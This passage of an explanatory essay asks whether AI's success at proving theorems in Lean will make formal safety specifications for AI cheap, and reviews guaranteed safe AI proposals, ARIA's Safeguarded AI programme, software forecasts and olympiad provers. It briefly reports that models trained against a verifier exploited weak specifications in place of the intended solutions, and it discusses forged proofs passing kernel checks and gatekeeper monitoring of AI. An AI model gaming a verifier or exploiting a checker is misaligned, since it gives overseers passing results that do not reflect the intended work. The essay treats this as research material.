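# Does AI progress in formalizing mathematics show that formal safety specifications will soon be cheap?

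## What a formal specification is, and the work that goes into one

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with fixed rules of meaning, of what a system must or must not do. Engineers write specifications to prove that a program or device behaves correctly on every input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. The method is old and expensive, and engineers have so far used it only for a narrow set of critical software, such as compilers and cryptography. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, attributes the expense to writing the specification and finding a proof that the program meets it.

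AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, at least in mathematics. Some AI safety researchers expect this progress to make specifications easy to produce too. They include proponents of guaranteed safe AI, a group of proposals that would require an AI's outputs to come with a checkable proof of safety. Whether they are right depends on what work goes into writing a specification.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

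A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The software checks every step mechanically. An October 2026 explainer in The Indian Express describes how the mathematician Tom Hales used one to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to a machine check, which took about 20 work-years.

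Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the recent AI results. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Part of the goal, according to Lean's manual, is a small logical kernel that other people can implement themselves. The kernel is the program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly a description that an object may or may not fit, and a proof of the statement is an object that fits it. Checking a proof therefore means working out the type of an expression, which may be enormous, and comparing it with the type claimed. This is mechanical, and a couple of thousand lines of code are enough to do it, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

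The parts of the system outside the kernel don't have to be reliable. An editor, a search program or a language model may propose a proof, but the proof must reach the kernel fully spelled out, and the kernel rejects any wrong step. Readers of a Lean proof therefore don't need to trust whoever wrote it.

Few people who formalize mathematics start from nothing, because they can build on libraries such as Mathlib, the shared, community-reviewed library of formal mathematics for Lean. According to the same lecture notes, Mathlib held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026. A newcomer who wants to state something about prime numbers or derivatives will find those concepts already defined.

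The largest test of this arrangement came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He had found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which no human could digest, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a log of the checks, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker, written in Rust, accepted the exported proof in just under 28 minutes, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

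Several checkers are useful because a kernel is software and has bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) for 28 July describe one that let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted. The Rust checker did not share that bug but had a different one, and the bug's discoverer showed that a single forged proof could exploit both. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, reports a short spike of such findings during the year, as AI models became good at finding bugs. Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*, describes the remedy he worked on, a checker with its own formal proof of correctness. He calls the worry that AI agents will exploit the kernel without being asked theoretical, because he has seen none try it. These defects are real, but they are in a small, fixed program, and each repair benefits every later proof.

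### What the kernel does not check

Lean's reference manual tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean's kernel checks only the proof's validity. Even the manual's strictest procedure, meant for proofs from untrusted sources, begins with a person writing the intended statement in a separate file. A tool then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The manual lists the assumptions that remain, and one is that the file contains no human error.

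Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line: every complex number at which the zeta function is zero, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Even this line takes some care to read. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must return something everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there by convention and the statement excludes that point. The line is short only because others had already formalized the mathematics it refers to. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with the formal statement of the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and in number theory then vetted the statement.

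Without that vetting, a proof can be correct but useless because it proves the wrong statement. In an example from the lecture notes on autoformalization (machine translation of informal text into a formal language), someone wants to formalize "every prime greater than 2 is odd" but instead writes a theorem about every prime that equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuously true, and the kernel accepts its proof. A statement that is well formed but doesn't match its source's meaning is usually called a misformalization.

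### A sorting function

Software shows the same thing with less mathematics. Suppose a programmer wants a function f that sorts lists of whole numbers, and specifies it like this: the output is in order. Formally, for every list x and all positions i < j in the output,

f(x)ᵢ ≤ f(x)ⱼ.

Now let f ignore its input and return the empty list. The empty list has no positions, so no pair i < j exists that could break the condition, and f meets the specification for every x. In Lean the program and its proof take two lines:

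```lean
def f (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []
theorem f_in_order (x : List Nat) : (f x).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The kernel correctly accepts this, since the theorem is true. The error is in the specification, which leaves out a requirement so obvious that the programmer never thought of it.

So the programmer adds the condition that the output is a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every number occurs in f(x) exactly as often as it occurs in x. The empty list now fails for x = [3, 1, 2], because 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output. The claim that f meets the specification is now false, so no amount of searching will find a proof. If the programmer had asked only that the output contain the same numbers as the input, without regard to how often each occurs, a function that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] would have passed.

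Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each input, the same numbers in ascending order, with each appearing as many times as it does in the input. Specifications this tight are rare. If the list holds customer records sorted by age, two customers aged 40 may come out in either order, and another part of the program may depend on which comes first. Neither condition limits running time, either. A function that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ordered one meets this specification, but for a list of 20 different numbers it could have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements.

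Real specifications have the same form. One of the main theorems about a verified compression program, printed in the blog post *who watches the watchers*, is that for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The theorem is clear and useful, but on its own it doesn't require the program to compress anything. A pair of functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

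An optimizer may submit the empty-list function, which a human programmer is unlikely to do. Tan trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language that attaches proofs to code, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that models had been exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions.

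### Six parts of the work

A heating controller illustrates parts of the work that are easy to miss in the sorting example. Suppose the controller switches the heater on when the room drops below 19 °C and off when the room rises above 21 °C, and the owner wants a proof that the controller keeps the room comfortable.

Somebody has to decide what "comfortable" requires, which we will call *choice*. The owner might choose 18 to 22 °C, but a room that starts the morning at 10 °C can't reach that range at once, so the owner must also decide whether the warm-up counts. Other decisions are whether the heater may switch on and off every few seconds and whether fuel use matters. The sorting example required a similar choice about customers of equal age.

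*Translation* means taking a requirement already stated in words and writing it in the formal language. For example, "Once the room is in the band, it stays there" becomes "for every time s, if the temperature is between 18 and 22 at s, then it is between 18 and 22 at every later time t." Mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. "There is a time after which the temperature stays between 18 and 22" looks similar, but it allows the room to leave the band and stay below freezing for a month before that time.

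The formal sentence needs *definitions* of the concepts it refers to. For sorting, Lean already has "in order" and "rearrangement". For the heater, Mathlib has real numbers and derivatives, but probably not a thermostat. Supplying missing concepts can take even experts a long time. Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a frontier result in mathematics, a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of one key theorem. Existing definitions also come with conventions. In Mathlib, a number divided by zero is zero, so a specification that requires the average of the sensor readings to stay below 22 holds when every sensor is dead, because the average of no readings is 0/0 = 0.

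*Modelling* describes the system and its surroundings, and the result is a world model. Sorting needs next to none, since a list in a computer behaves much like a list in mathematics. The room needs an equation, for instance

dT/dt = k(T_out − T) + h·u,

where T is the room temperature, T_out the temperature outside, k the rate at which the room leaks heat, h the strength of the heater, and u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose measurements give h/k = 25, so that the heater can hold the room at most 25 degrees above the outdoors. An open window changes k. The theorem then remains true of the equation while the actual room gets cold.

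*Search* is finding the proof. Below 19 °C the heater is on, and the equation becomes dT/dt = k(T_out + 25 − T), which is positive whenever the outside temperature is at least −6 °C. The room therefore warms and cannot fall below 18 °C. Above 21 °C the heater is off, and the room cools if the outside temperature is at most 21 °C, so it cannot rise above 22 °C. A current AI prover should find this proof easily. The attempt also shows that the guarantee holds only while the outside temperature stays between −6 and 21 °C. The owner had not mentioned this assumption, and it now has to go into the specification.

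The last step is *validation*, which means checking faithfulness, or whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, means what the owner intended. Suppose someone swaps the two bounds and writes that the outside temperature is at least 21 and at most −6. No temperature satisfies that assumption, so the theorem holds for any controller, including one that never turns the heater on. A prover could help expose the mistake by trying and failing to prove that at least one outside temperature satisfies the assumption, just as trying the empty list exposed the weak sorting specification. But somebody has to think of the test, and a specification that passes it may still contain other errors.

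### Cheap to produce, cheap to trust

A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof without repeating the work of finding it. However much computing it took to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, checking it took minutes on a large machine once the statement was fixed. So if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people can trust them with little extra work.

A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof, but no comparable program can check whether a specification captures what people intended. A language model can write a page of formal requirements for almost nothing. Before anyone can trust that page, a person who knows what the system is for must read it, trace each definition to the conventions it relies on, and compare the whole with an intention that may not be written down anywhere. A second page roughly doubles this work, whereas a proof can grow a thousandfold without giving its human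 reader more to check.

Progress is best documented for search, and increasingly for translation. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working from a known proof, according to The Indian Express. These successes come from mathematics, where the other parts of the work are often light or already done, because a famous conjecture already states what must be proved, Mathlib supplies many of the definitions, and objects such as prime numbers don't have to be measured. Developers can also train a prover over millions of attempts without a human grader, because the kernel checks each proof. No program can check as reliably whether a statement is faithful or a model matches what it describes. Specifications of real systems will become cheap soon only if the gains in search and translation carry over to definitions, modelling and validation, or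 if those parts prove small in the systems that matter.

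## Safety programmes that expect AI to make specifications cheap

People who want AI systems to come with safety proofs accept that somebody has to write the specification. Many expect AI to do much of the writing, but they disagree about which parts it will do and when.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because they think testing can't give enough confidence that an AI system is safe. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

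### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In their framework, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof that anyone can check and otherwise with an upper bound on the probability of failure.

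Without a world model, a verifier can only check inputs and outputs. For example, it could show that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list, but not that the sequences the machine accepts are harmless, because that depends on biology.

Engineers write world models by hand where they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. For messier environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so assigns probabilities to outcomes. AI would then do most of the work, and people could still read the result. The researchers expect that getting such a model to predict accurately would be one of the main difficulties. They also rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide, and an AI-written program's level depends on how thoroughly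 people audit it. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole program, so experts would still have to validate the model even though AI drafts it.

The authors know that a world model can be wrong, and they want the guarantee to reflect this. In their simplest case, there is reason to believe that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. A proof that the AI stays safe for n steps then supports a confidence of at least

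(1 − ε)ⁿ

that it will stay safe in reality. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that comes to about 37%. A better prover does nothing for this number, because ε has to come from measurement and expert judgement.

The authors expect AI to help with specifications by suggesting candidates, criticizing proposals and finding cases where two candidates conflict. Finding conflicts could be very useful. For example, an AI might tell the owner of the heating controller from the previous section that one draft permits a cold first hour and another forbids it, and the owner could then pick. That would help with validation and show the owner a choice they might otherwise have missed. The authors conclude from possibilities like these that AI progress will tend to make good specifications easier to create.

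Their own discussion also gives a reason for doubt, because they infer that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for an AI that is good at planning. "Harm" is hard to define, so engineers look for a proxy that they can measure. A proxy may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it once an AI optimizes for the proxy (Goodhart's law). More capable AI would then make drafts easier to produce but also raise the standard they have to meet. Which effect is larger is an open question.

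The plan for the verifier is the most concrete of the three, and it includes translation as well as search. Language models would extract statements and definitions from the existing literature in mathematics and computer science and formalize them. A prover would then try to prove the formal statements. If it succeeded, and the formal statement was useful for proving other things as its informal counterpart is, the formal version would count as a correct translation. The developers would train the translator on that pair and the prover on the proof, then repeat the cycle. According to the plan, a full solution may be possible "in the coming years".

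This loop tests whether a formal statement is useful instead of having a person check that it is faithful. That could work quite well in mathematics. A prover would immediately prove the earlier vacuous theorem about primes that equal 4, but nobody could use it to derive anything about odd primes, so it would fail the usefulness test. A theorem in number theory has many related results that can expose a bad translation in this way, but the requirement that a room be comfortable has hardly any.

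The paper also proposes training this prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it has no significant knowledge of the outside world. The paper counts this as a safety advantage because it would limit what the system could do if it sought power. But without that knowledge, the prover couldn't help much in describing a power grid.

The paper also makes an argument about cost that could hold even if the first specification took years to write. Developers have to repeat thorough testing for each new AI system, but a good specification could serve for many systems, which would make checking each later one inexpensive. The paper calls all three components difficult, and it calls for people to decide through collective deliberation which risks society accepts.

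### From finding proofs to formalizing engineering

Two of the 17 authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made a more confident case the year before. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argued that provable safety would soon be technically feasible and was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They break the production of proof-carrying code (software that comes with a proof of its own compliance) into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with advanced AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. They consider generating the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps.

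Tegmark and Omohundro had reason to be optimistic about proof. In 2020, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. They expected the trend to continue because finding a proof is a search among strings of symbols. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but a valid proof is quick to recognize, and AI had already mastered other searches of this kind, such as Go. Breaking a proof into parts also makes the search much smaller. If a proof of length 2n requires searching 2²ⁿ candidates, two separate proofs of length n require only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about 2 million candidates instead of about 1.1 trillion.

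None of this reasoning applies to specifications. For those, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest beginning with easy ones. They set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with computer security, where they consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is short, but a useful version needs a definition of "access" and a model of the hardware, because a thief with a stolen password holds valid credentials and an attacker who reads the memory chip directly may never log in. They do want hardware with proofs of its own, and they list as an unsolved research problem how to bound the error in describing a physical device as a computation. Of the six parts of the work, translation is easy in their example, while definitions and modelling remain to be done.

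Their claim that proof is the *only* path draws on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms permits can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some permitted situation violates it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that situation. A missing proof should therefore worry a defender, but the argument doesn't establish whether the axioms describe the actual computer.

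Omohundro later went further, in an online exchange with critics of guaranteed safe AI. He expects AI to rapidly turn textbooks, manuals, design documents and scientific papers into formal models, until all scientific and engineering knowledge exists in a precise formal form. He gives the example of bridges, where engineers have rules for sound structures, tables of material properties, and a good idea of where their equations hold. Once someone has encoded the rules and a design in Lean, "this design follows the rules" is a theorem, and anyone can check its proof without trusting the designer.

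That would be valuable, and Omohundro's proposal is the most direct statement of the expectation that autoformalization will carry over from mathematics to real systems. The proposal covers translation and much of the work on definitions, but it doesn't obviously cover modelling. In the bridge example, engineers had already done the modelling over generations and recorded the results in their manuals. There is no such manual to translate for an AI agent that orders drugs for a hospital. Omohundro also accepts that today's engineering rules would not protect against hostile AI. To protect against it, he wants proofs covering every attack open to a specified class of adversaries, which somebody would first have to describe.

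### Safeguarded AI, from 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple pursued the idea by designing Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research. The programme's budget was £59 million, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. ARIA publishes its plans and revises them, so they provide a dated record of what the programme's directors expected from AI.

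In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the first plan in February 2024 and revised it after public feedback. The aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. This would require mathematical models of systems such as electricity grids and hospital supply chains. Dalrymple expected AI "copilots" of human or near-human ability to develop these models with human experts, using tools that didn't require the experts to be mathematicians. Teams of humans would have to audit the models because every later guarantee would depend on them.

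In 2024 Dalrymple assumed that such copilots would take special effort to build. Researchers on a machine-learning track would fine-tune existing AI systems to translate between human and formal language, and to help scientists and engineers describe an operating environment and its specifications. The listed tasks included pulling physical parameters out of spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extracting mathematical models from scientific papers, and conjecturing models from data alone. So he expected AI to help with translation, definitions and modelling as well as search. He left the choice of specifications to "diverse groups of stakeholders" and set aside money for social scientists to work out how they should deliberate.

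He also wanted to try this only on applications that were "known in principle", meaning that scientists already had a solid informal understanding of them and could measure them well enough. The difficulty should come from the number of components. These criteria are sensible for a demonstration, but a success would be little evidence about fields where nobody yet has a good informal model.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), dated 25 June, called for proposals for the second phase of the machine-learning track. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organization, according to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. Five months later it cancelled the track. In an ARIA interview on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win the award, because a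 dedicated team now seemed much less valuable than it had at the start. He expected many of the capabilities it was supposed to develop "to come online soon by default" through AI companies' ordinary work.

Dalrymple's evidence was that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete. He cancelled a funding competition shortly before applications closed, which shows that he believed his forecast but isn't evidence that the forecast is right. METR's measurements are relevant to only part of it, because they cover software tasks, and the cancelled track was also supposed to produce AI that could describe physical environments. A model may get much better at programming and still leave out the open window in the heating example.

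Dalrymple also argued that the programme's tools could help AI companies train better models, because a trusted kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases. That is true of proofs, but Tan's models were rewarded for satisfying weak specifications even though a verifier checked their work.

The choice of first application also changed. In 2024, the candidates included balancing electricity grids and optimizing clinical trials. By the time of the interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He favoured it partly because results in information technology arrive faster. A firewall is also much easier to model than the grid behind it, because it handles data in known formats.

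Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme as technical specialist and was now its director, published the next plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She reports that the £18 million went to the tools for modelling and verification. Her plan is more explicit than the 2024 one about where the difficulty lies. As proof search grows, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit carefully.

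She therefore wants tools that help people articulate goals and assumptions, including knowledge that is tacit or spread across several parties. Other tools would help people audit a specification by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A monitor would compare a running system with its world model and warn when the two diverge. The 2024 plan already included tools for eliciting goals and auditing models, but ARIA has since stopped funding AI that writes formal models and put the money into the tools that people and AI systems would use to produce and examine them.

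Ammann hopes that a small human team can steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. If that works, validation will take less human work too. She presents this as a research goal, and her open questions include how fast these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other engineering. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, where causes are uncertain, she suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

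### Forecasts from software engineering

Outside AI safety, the argument is mostly about the price of ordinary software. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. By 2009, researchers had spent 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, or about half a working day per line. AI systems can already write proofs under an expert's guidance, and Kleppmann finds it easy to imagine full automation "in the next few years".

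He doesn't extend this forecast to specifications. He expects them to become the challenge instead, because someone must still make sure that the proved properties are the ones people care about, which takes expertise and careful thought. He still calls this progress, since writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand".

Suppose that a proof takes P person-years of work and a specification takes S. If proofs no longer took any human work, the total would fall from P + S to S. If the specification used to be a tenth of the total, verification would take a tenth of the work, and better provers couldn't reduce it any further. That reduction alone may well be enough to support Kleppmann's conclusion that verification will become mainstream. But he gives a figure only for the proof, and he compares specifications with human-written proofs, which he expects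 to disappear. His comparison implies only that a specification takes less than 20 person-years, which could still be many years of work.

Kleppmann also imagines AI translating between natural and formal language. He acknowledges that some subtleties might get lost, but considers the risk manageable. That judgment is harder to accept because he also hopes programmers will stop reading AI-generated code, as they stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. They would then have one fewer chance to notice a mistranslated requirement.

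Mike Dodds works at Galois, an American company that builds verification tools for clients such as Amazon's cloud division and the US defence research agency DARPA. His abstract for an April 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (Dodds, 2026), starts from AI's results in mathematics. He notes that mathematicians and engineers use the same tools, and that the difficulty of the mathematical reasoning has always limited the engineers. If that reasoning becomes easy, they could eliminate whole classes of bugs, or verify generated code as fast as AI writes it. Dodds presents these outcomes only as possibilities, gives no date, and doesn't mention specifications in the abstract.

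According to an unsigned summary of his lecture, *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), Dodds described specification as the deepest of the unsolved problems and the one that better AI is least likely to solve by itself. The summary is second-hand, so his exact position is uncertain, but it includes two reasons that deserve attention whoever gave them. First, an AI that writes its own specification would be setting the standard used to judge its own work. Second, people have traditionally improved specifications while struggling with proofs, so they would lose a source of corrections if AI did the proving.

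The heating controller shows how that second loss could happen. The attempt at a proof exposed the unstated assumption about the outside temperature. An AI prover would run into the same gap. It could report the missing assumption to the owner, in which case little is lost, or it could add the assumption and carry on. Which of these happens will depend on how the tools are designed, which is a good reason for the auditing work that ARIA now funds.

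The summary also lists modelling as unsolved, because a formal model of a program must represent the programming language, the hardware and the operating system correctly, and there can still be bugs just outside what the model covers. Galois itself sounds more optimistic on its marketing page *technology with real-world impact*, which lists generating specifications among the tasks that AI can automate. The two positions are compatible if "generating" means producing a draft that an expert then checks.

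### Which parts of the work, and by when

The table sorts these forecasts by the six parts of the work.

| Forecast | AI does or eases | People do, or unsolved | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Search, translation | Choice and validation, with AI help; modelling of hardware | "Soon", for proofs |
| Dalrymple, first ARIA plan, 2024 | Search, translation, definitions, modelling | Validation, choice | A demonstration in one narrow domain by the programme's end |
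| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Search, translation, drafts of models and specifications | Validation, with AI help; choice | "In the coming years", for search and translation |
| Omohundro, later exchange | Search, translation, definitions | Modelling of adversaries | "Rapidly", no year |
| ARIA, November 2025 | "Many" capabilities of the cancelled track, without a list | Human oversight | "Soon" |
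| Kleppmann, December 2025 | Search, perhaps translation | Validation, choice | "Next few years", for search |
| Dodds, April 2026 | Search | Modelling and specification, according to the unsigned summary | None |
| Ammann, May 2026 | Search, drafts of models and specifications | Validation and choice, with new tools | Programme ends in late 2027; no date for wider use |

Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann all co-wrote Dalrymple's 2024 paper, so most of the table follows one group of people as they revise their views, and the rows are less independent than they look. Kleppmann and Dodds come from software engineering and are interested for different reasons.

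The forecasters give both a rough date and a mechanism only for search, and in mathematics their forecasts have largely proved right. In 2023, when AI's best results were on theorems that humans had already proved and formalized, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would soon have the abilities they needed for proofs. This success is some reason to take their forecasts seriously, but it is weaker evidence about modelling and validation, for which they described no comparable mechanism.

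Two arguments lead from today's provers to cheap specifications, and forecasters don't always distinguish them. The first is that AI can now prove theorems, so the rest of formal work will follow. Kleppmann and Ammann both avoid this inference by treating the specification as the part that remains difficult. The second is that AI with greater general ability will also be better at proposing and criticizing specifications. Dalrymple and his co-authors expect this, and the 2025 budget decision rests on the same expectation. The second argument is stronger, since a model that can read an engineering manual and hold a conversation with its author has skills that a pure prover lacks. How much it supports cheap specifications depends on where the recent gains in mathematics came from. If they came mostly from training against a kernel that checks every attempt, they may be limited to areas where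 such a kernel exists. If they came mostly from broader improvements in the underlying models, those models should also be getting better at noticing that a requirement is missing.

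## Provers and olympiad problems: tests of proof search

The forecasts about proof search have held up best, and much of the evidence for them comes from mathematics competitions. The best-known competition is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six difficult problems. Before an AI system can prove its solutions in Lean, somebody has to state each problem in Lean. How much the result shows about specifications depends heavily on who does this.

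### How AlphaProof works

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, became the first AI to reach the standard of an IMO silver medal. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had used to master chess, shogi and Go. It treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is whatever the player still has to prove, a move is one proof step in Lean, and the player wins when nothing is left to prove. For example, a player trying to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n can make a move that treats even n and odd n separately. Lean then replaces the original goal with two smaller ones, and the player has to prove both.

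A prover needs training problems written in Lean, and people had written relatively few. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the developers fine-tuned Gemini, the company's general language model, to translate informal problems into formal statements, and gave it about a million problems. The prover trained on about 80 million formal statements, according to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, which covered the method when *Nature* published it in November 2025. If both figures describe the same dataset, the fine-tuned model wrote an average of about 80 formal versions of each problem.

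AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove these statements, with Lean alone checking the proofs. Whenever Lean accepted one, training adjusted the language model to make such steps more likely, and the system could then solve harder problems.

AlphaProof continued training during the contest. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated variations, such as special cases, and trained on those until it found a full solution. Dong-A Ilbo reports that it generated millions of variations.

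AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. The geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers awarded the solutions 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days, far longer than the students had.

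Before any of this, people translated the six problems into formal language by hand. Google DeepMind had built a translator that could produce millions of formal statements, but didn't rely on it for these six.

### Why a wrong translation can still train a prover

A translator working at this scale will make mistakes, but most of them do little harm. If it turns "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into "every prime is odd", the result is false, because 2 is prime, but AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. If it writes "every prime greater than 3 is odd", the result is true, and the proof is much the same as the one intended. Both misformalizations are still good exercises, and the kernel can check their proofs or disproofs correctly because it doesn't use the original sentence.

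This use of autoformalization therefore doesn't require the translations to be faithful. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no error rate for them, but even if a third of the 80 million statements were unfaithful, the prover would still have more than 50 million faithful problems to practise on, and it could practise on the unfaithful ones too. The owner of a heating controller, by contrast, needs one particular statement to be right, and a one-in-three chance that it's wrong would make the proof close to worthless.

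Provers can tolerate only some mistranslation in their training problems. A prover learns nothing from a problem that mistranslation has made trivial, and if every problem were garbled, it would become skilled in mathematics of no interest. Developers of later systems filtered their training material for reasons like these. For *Seed-Prover*, Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) left out problems that their model proved in more than a quarter of its attempts. For *Aristotle*, the Harmonic team (2025) discarded proofs that were too trivial and, where a problem came with a written proof, used an automated judge to discard formal proofs that didn't match it. Faithful translations are probably better training material generally, but an error rate that would be unacceptable in a specification only makes a prover's training somewhat less efficient.

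### Formal solutions at the 2025 olympiad

By the spring of 2025, developers were using general language models to plan formal proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to sketch a proof in ordinary language and write the main steps in Lean, leaving gaps for the details. A much smaller model filled the gaps one at a time. The researchers trained their prover on the assembled proofs and then on its own attempts, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted an attempt and 0 if it didn't.

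The result was the best open prover at the time. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, it proved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of mostly school competition problems already stated in Lean. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a similar collection from the Putnam Competition for North American undergraduates.

Three months later, two systems produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. One of them, Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved four by the organizers' deadline and the fifth afterwards. Its separate geometry engine solved the geometry problem in 2 seconds once people had supplied the formulation. Three of the other problems required the setting that uses the most computation, in which the system proposes thousands of conjectures about a problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After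 days of this, it has several thousand proved facts to use. Human experts had translated all the problems into formal statements.

The other system, Aristotle, was built by the start-up Harmonic and also used a separate engine for geometry. For other problems, it wrote an informal proof, broke the proof into small lemmas, translated those into Lean and tried to prove them. If the main theorem remained unproved, it revised the lemmas and tried again. Harmonic ran many copies of this process in parallel, with a search model of more than 200 billion parameters.

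The Harmonic team reports that the translated lemmas typically contained errors, even after a round of correction. A faulty lemma might waste time, but it couldn't lead to a false result, because the finished proof still had to establish the original statement. The team translated that statement by hand and emphasizes that this was the only human formalization step. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* gives the same totals, counting ByteDance's four solutions by the deadline, and notes that the questions had to be adapted to the models.

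Many olympiad problems ask for an answer, such as the smallest constant with some property, as well as a proof. Both teams had a language model propose candidate answers first, so that the formal statement could assert a particular answer. If the statement had left a blank, a prover might have filled it with "the smallest constant with that property", which is true and trivial to prove. Lean would accept this, but any examiner would reject it, so even a six-problem contest needs some human judgement about what counts as a solution.

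Going from four problems to five may not be much progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems solved in 2025 were all significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved the year before. The sixth was significantly harder, and no system that reached the gold standard solved it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also announced gold-medal scores in 2025, each with five problems solved. Their systems wrote solutions in ordinary language, and people graded them. OpenAI declined an invitation from the IMO to take part in a Lean version because it was focusing on general reasoning in natural language, according to a statement by its researcher Noam Brown on Simon Willison's weblog.

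These results are some evidence about whether progress comes from training against a kernel or from better language models in general. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, according to the Harmonic team, and it matched the specialized provers without writing its solutions in Lean. This mildly supports the view that general ability will carry over to specifications. But an entry in natural language needs no formal statement, so the scores are not evidence of how well models translate problems into formal statements.

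### From 49 Putnam problems to all 672

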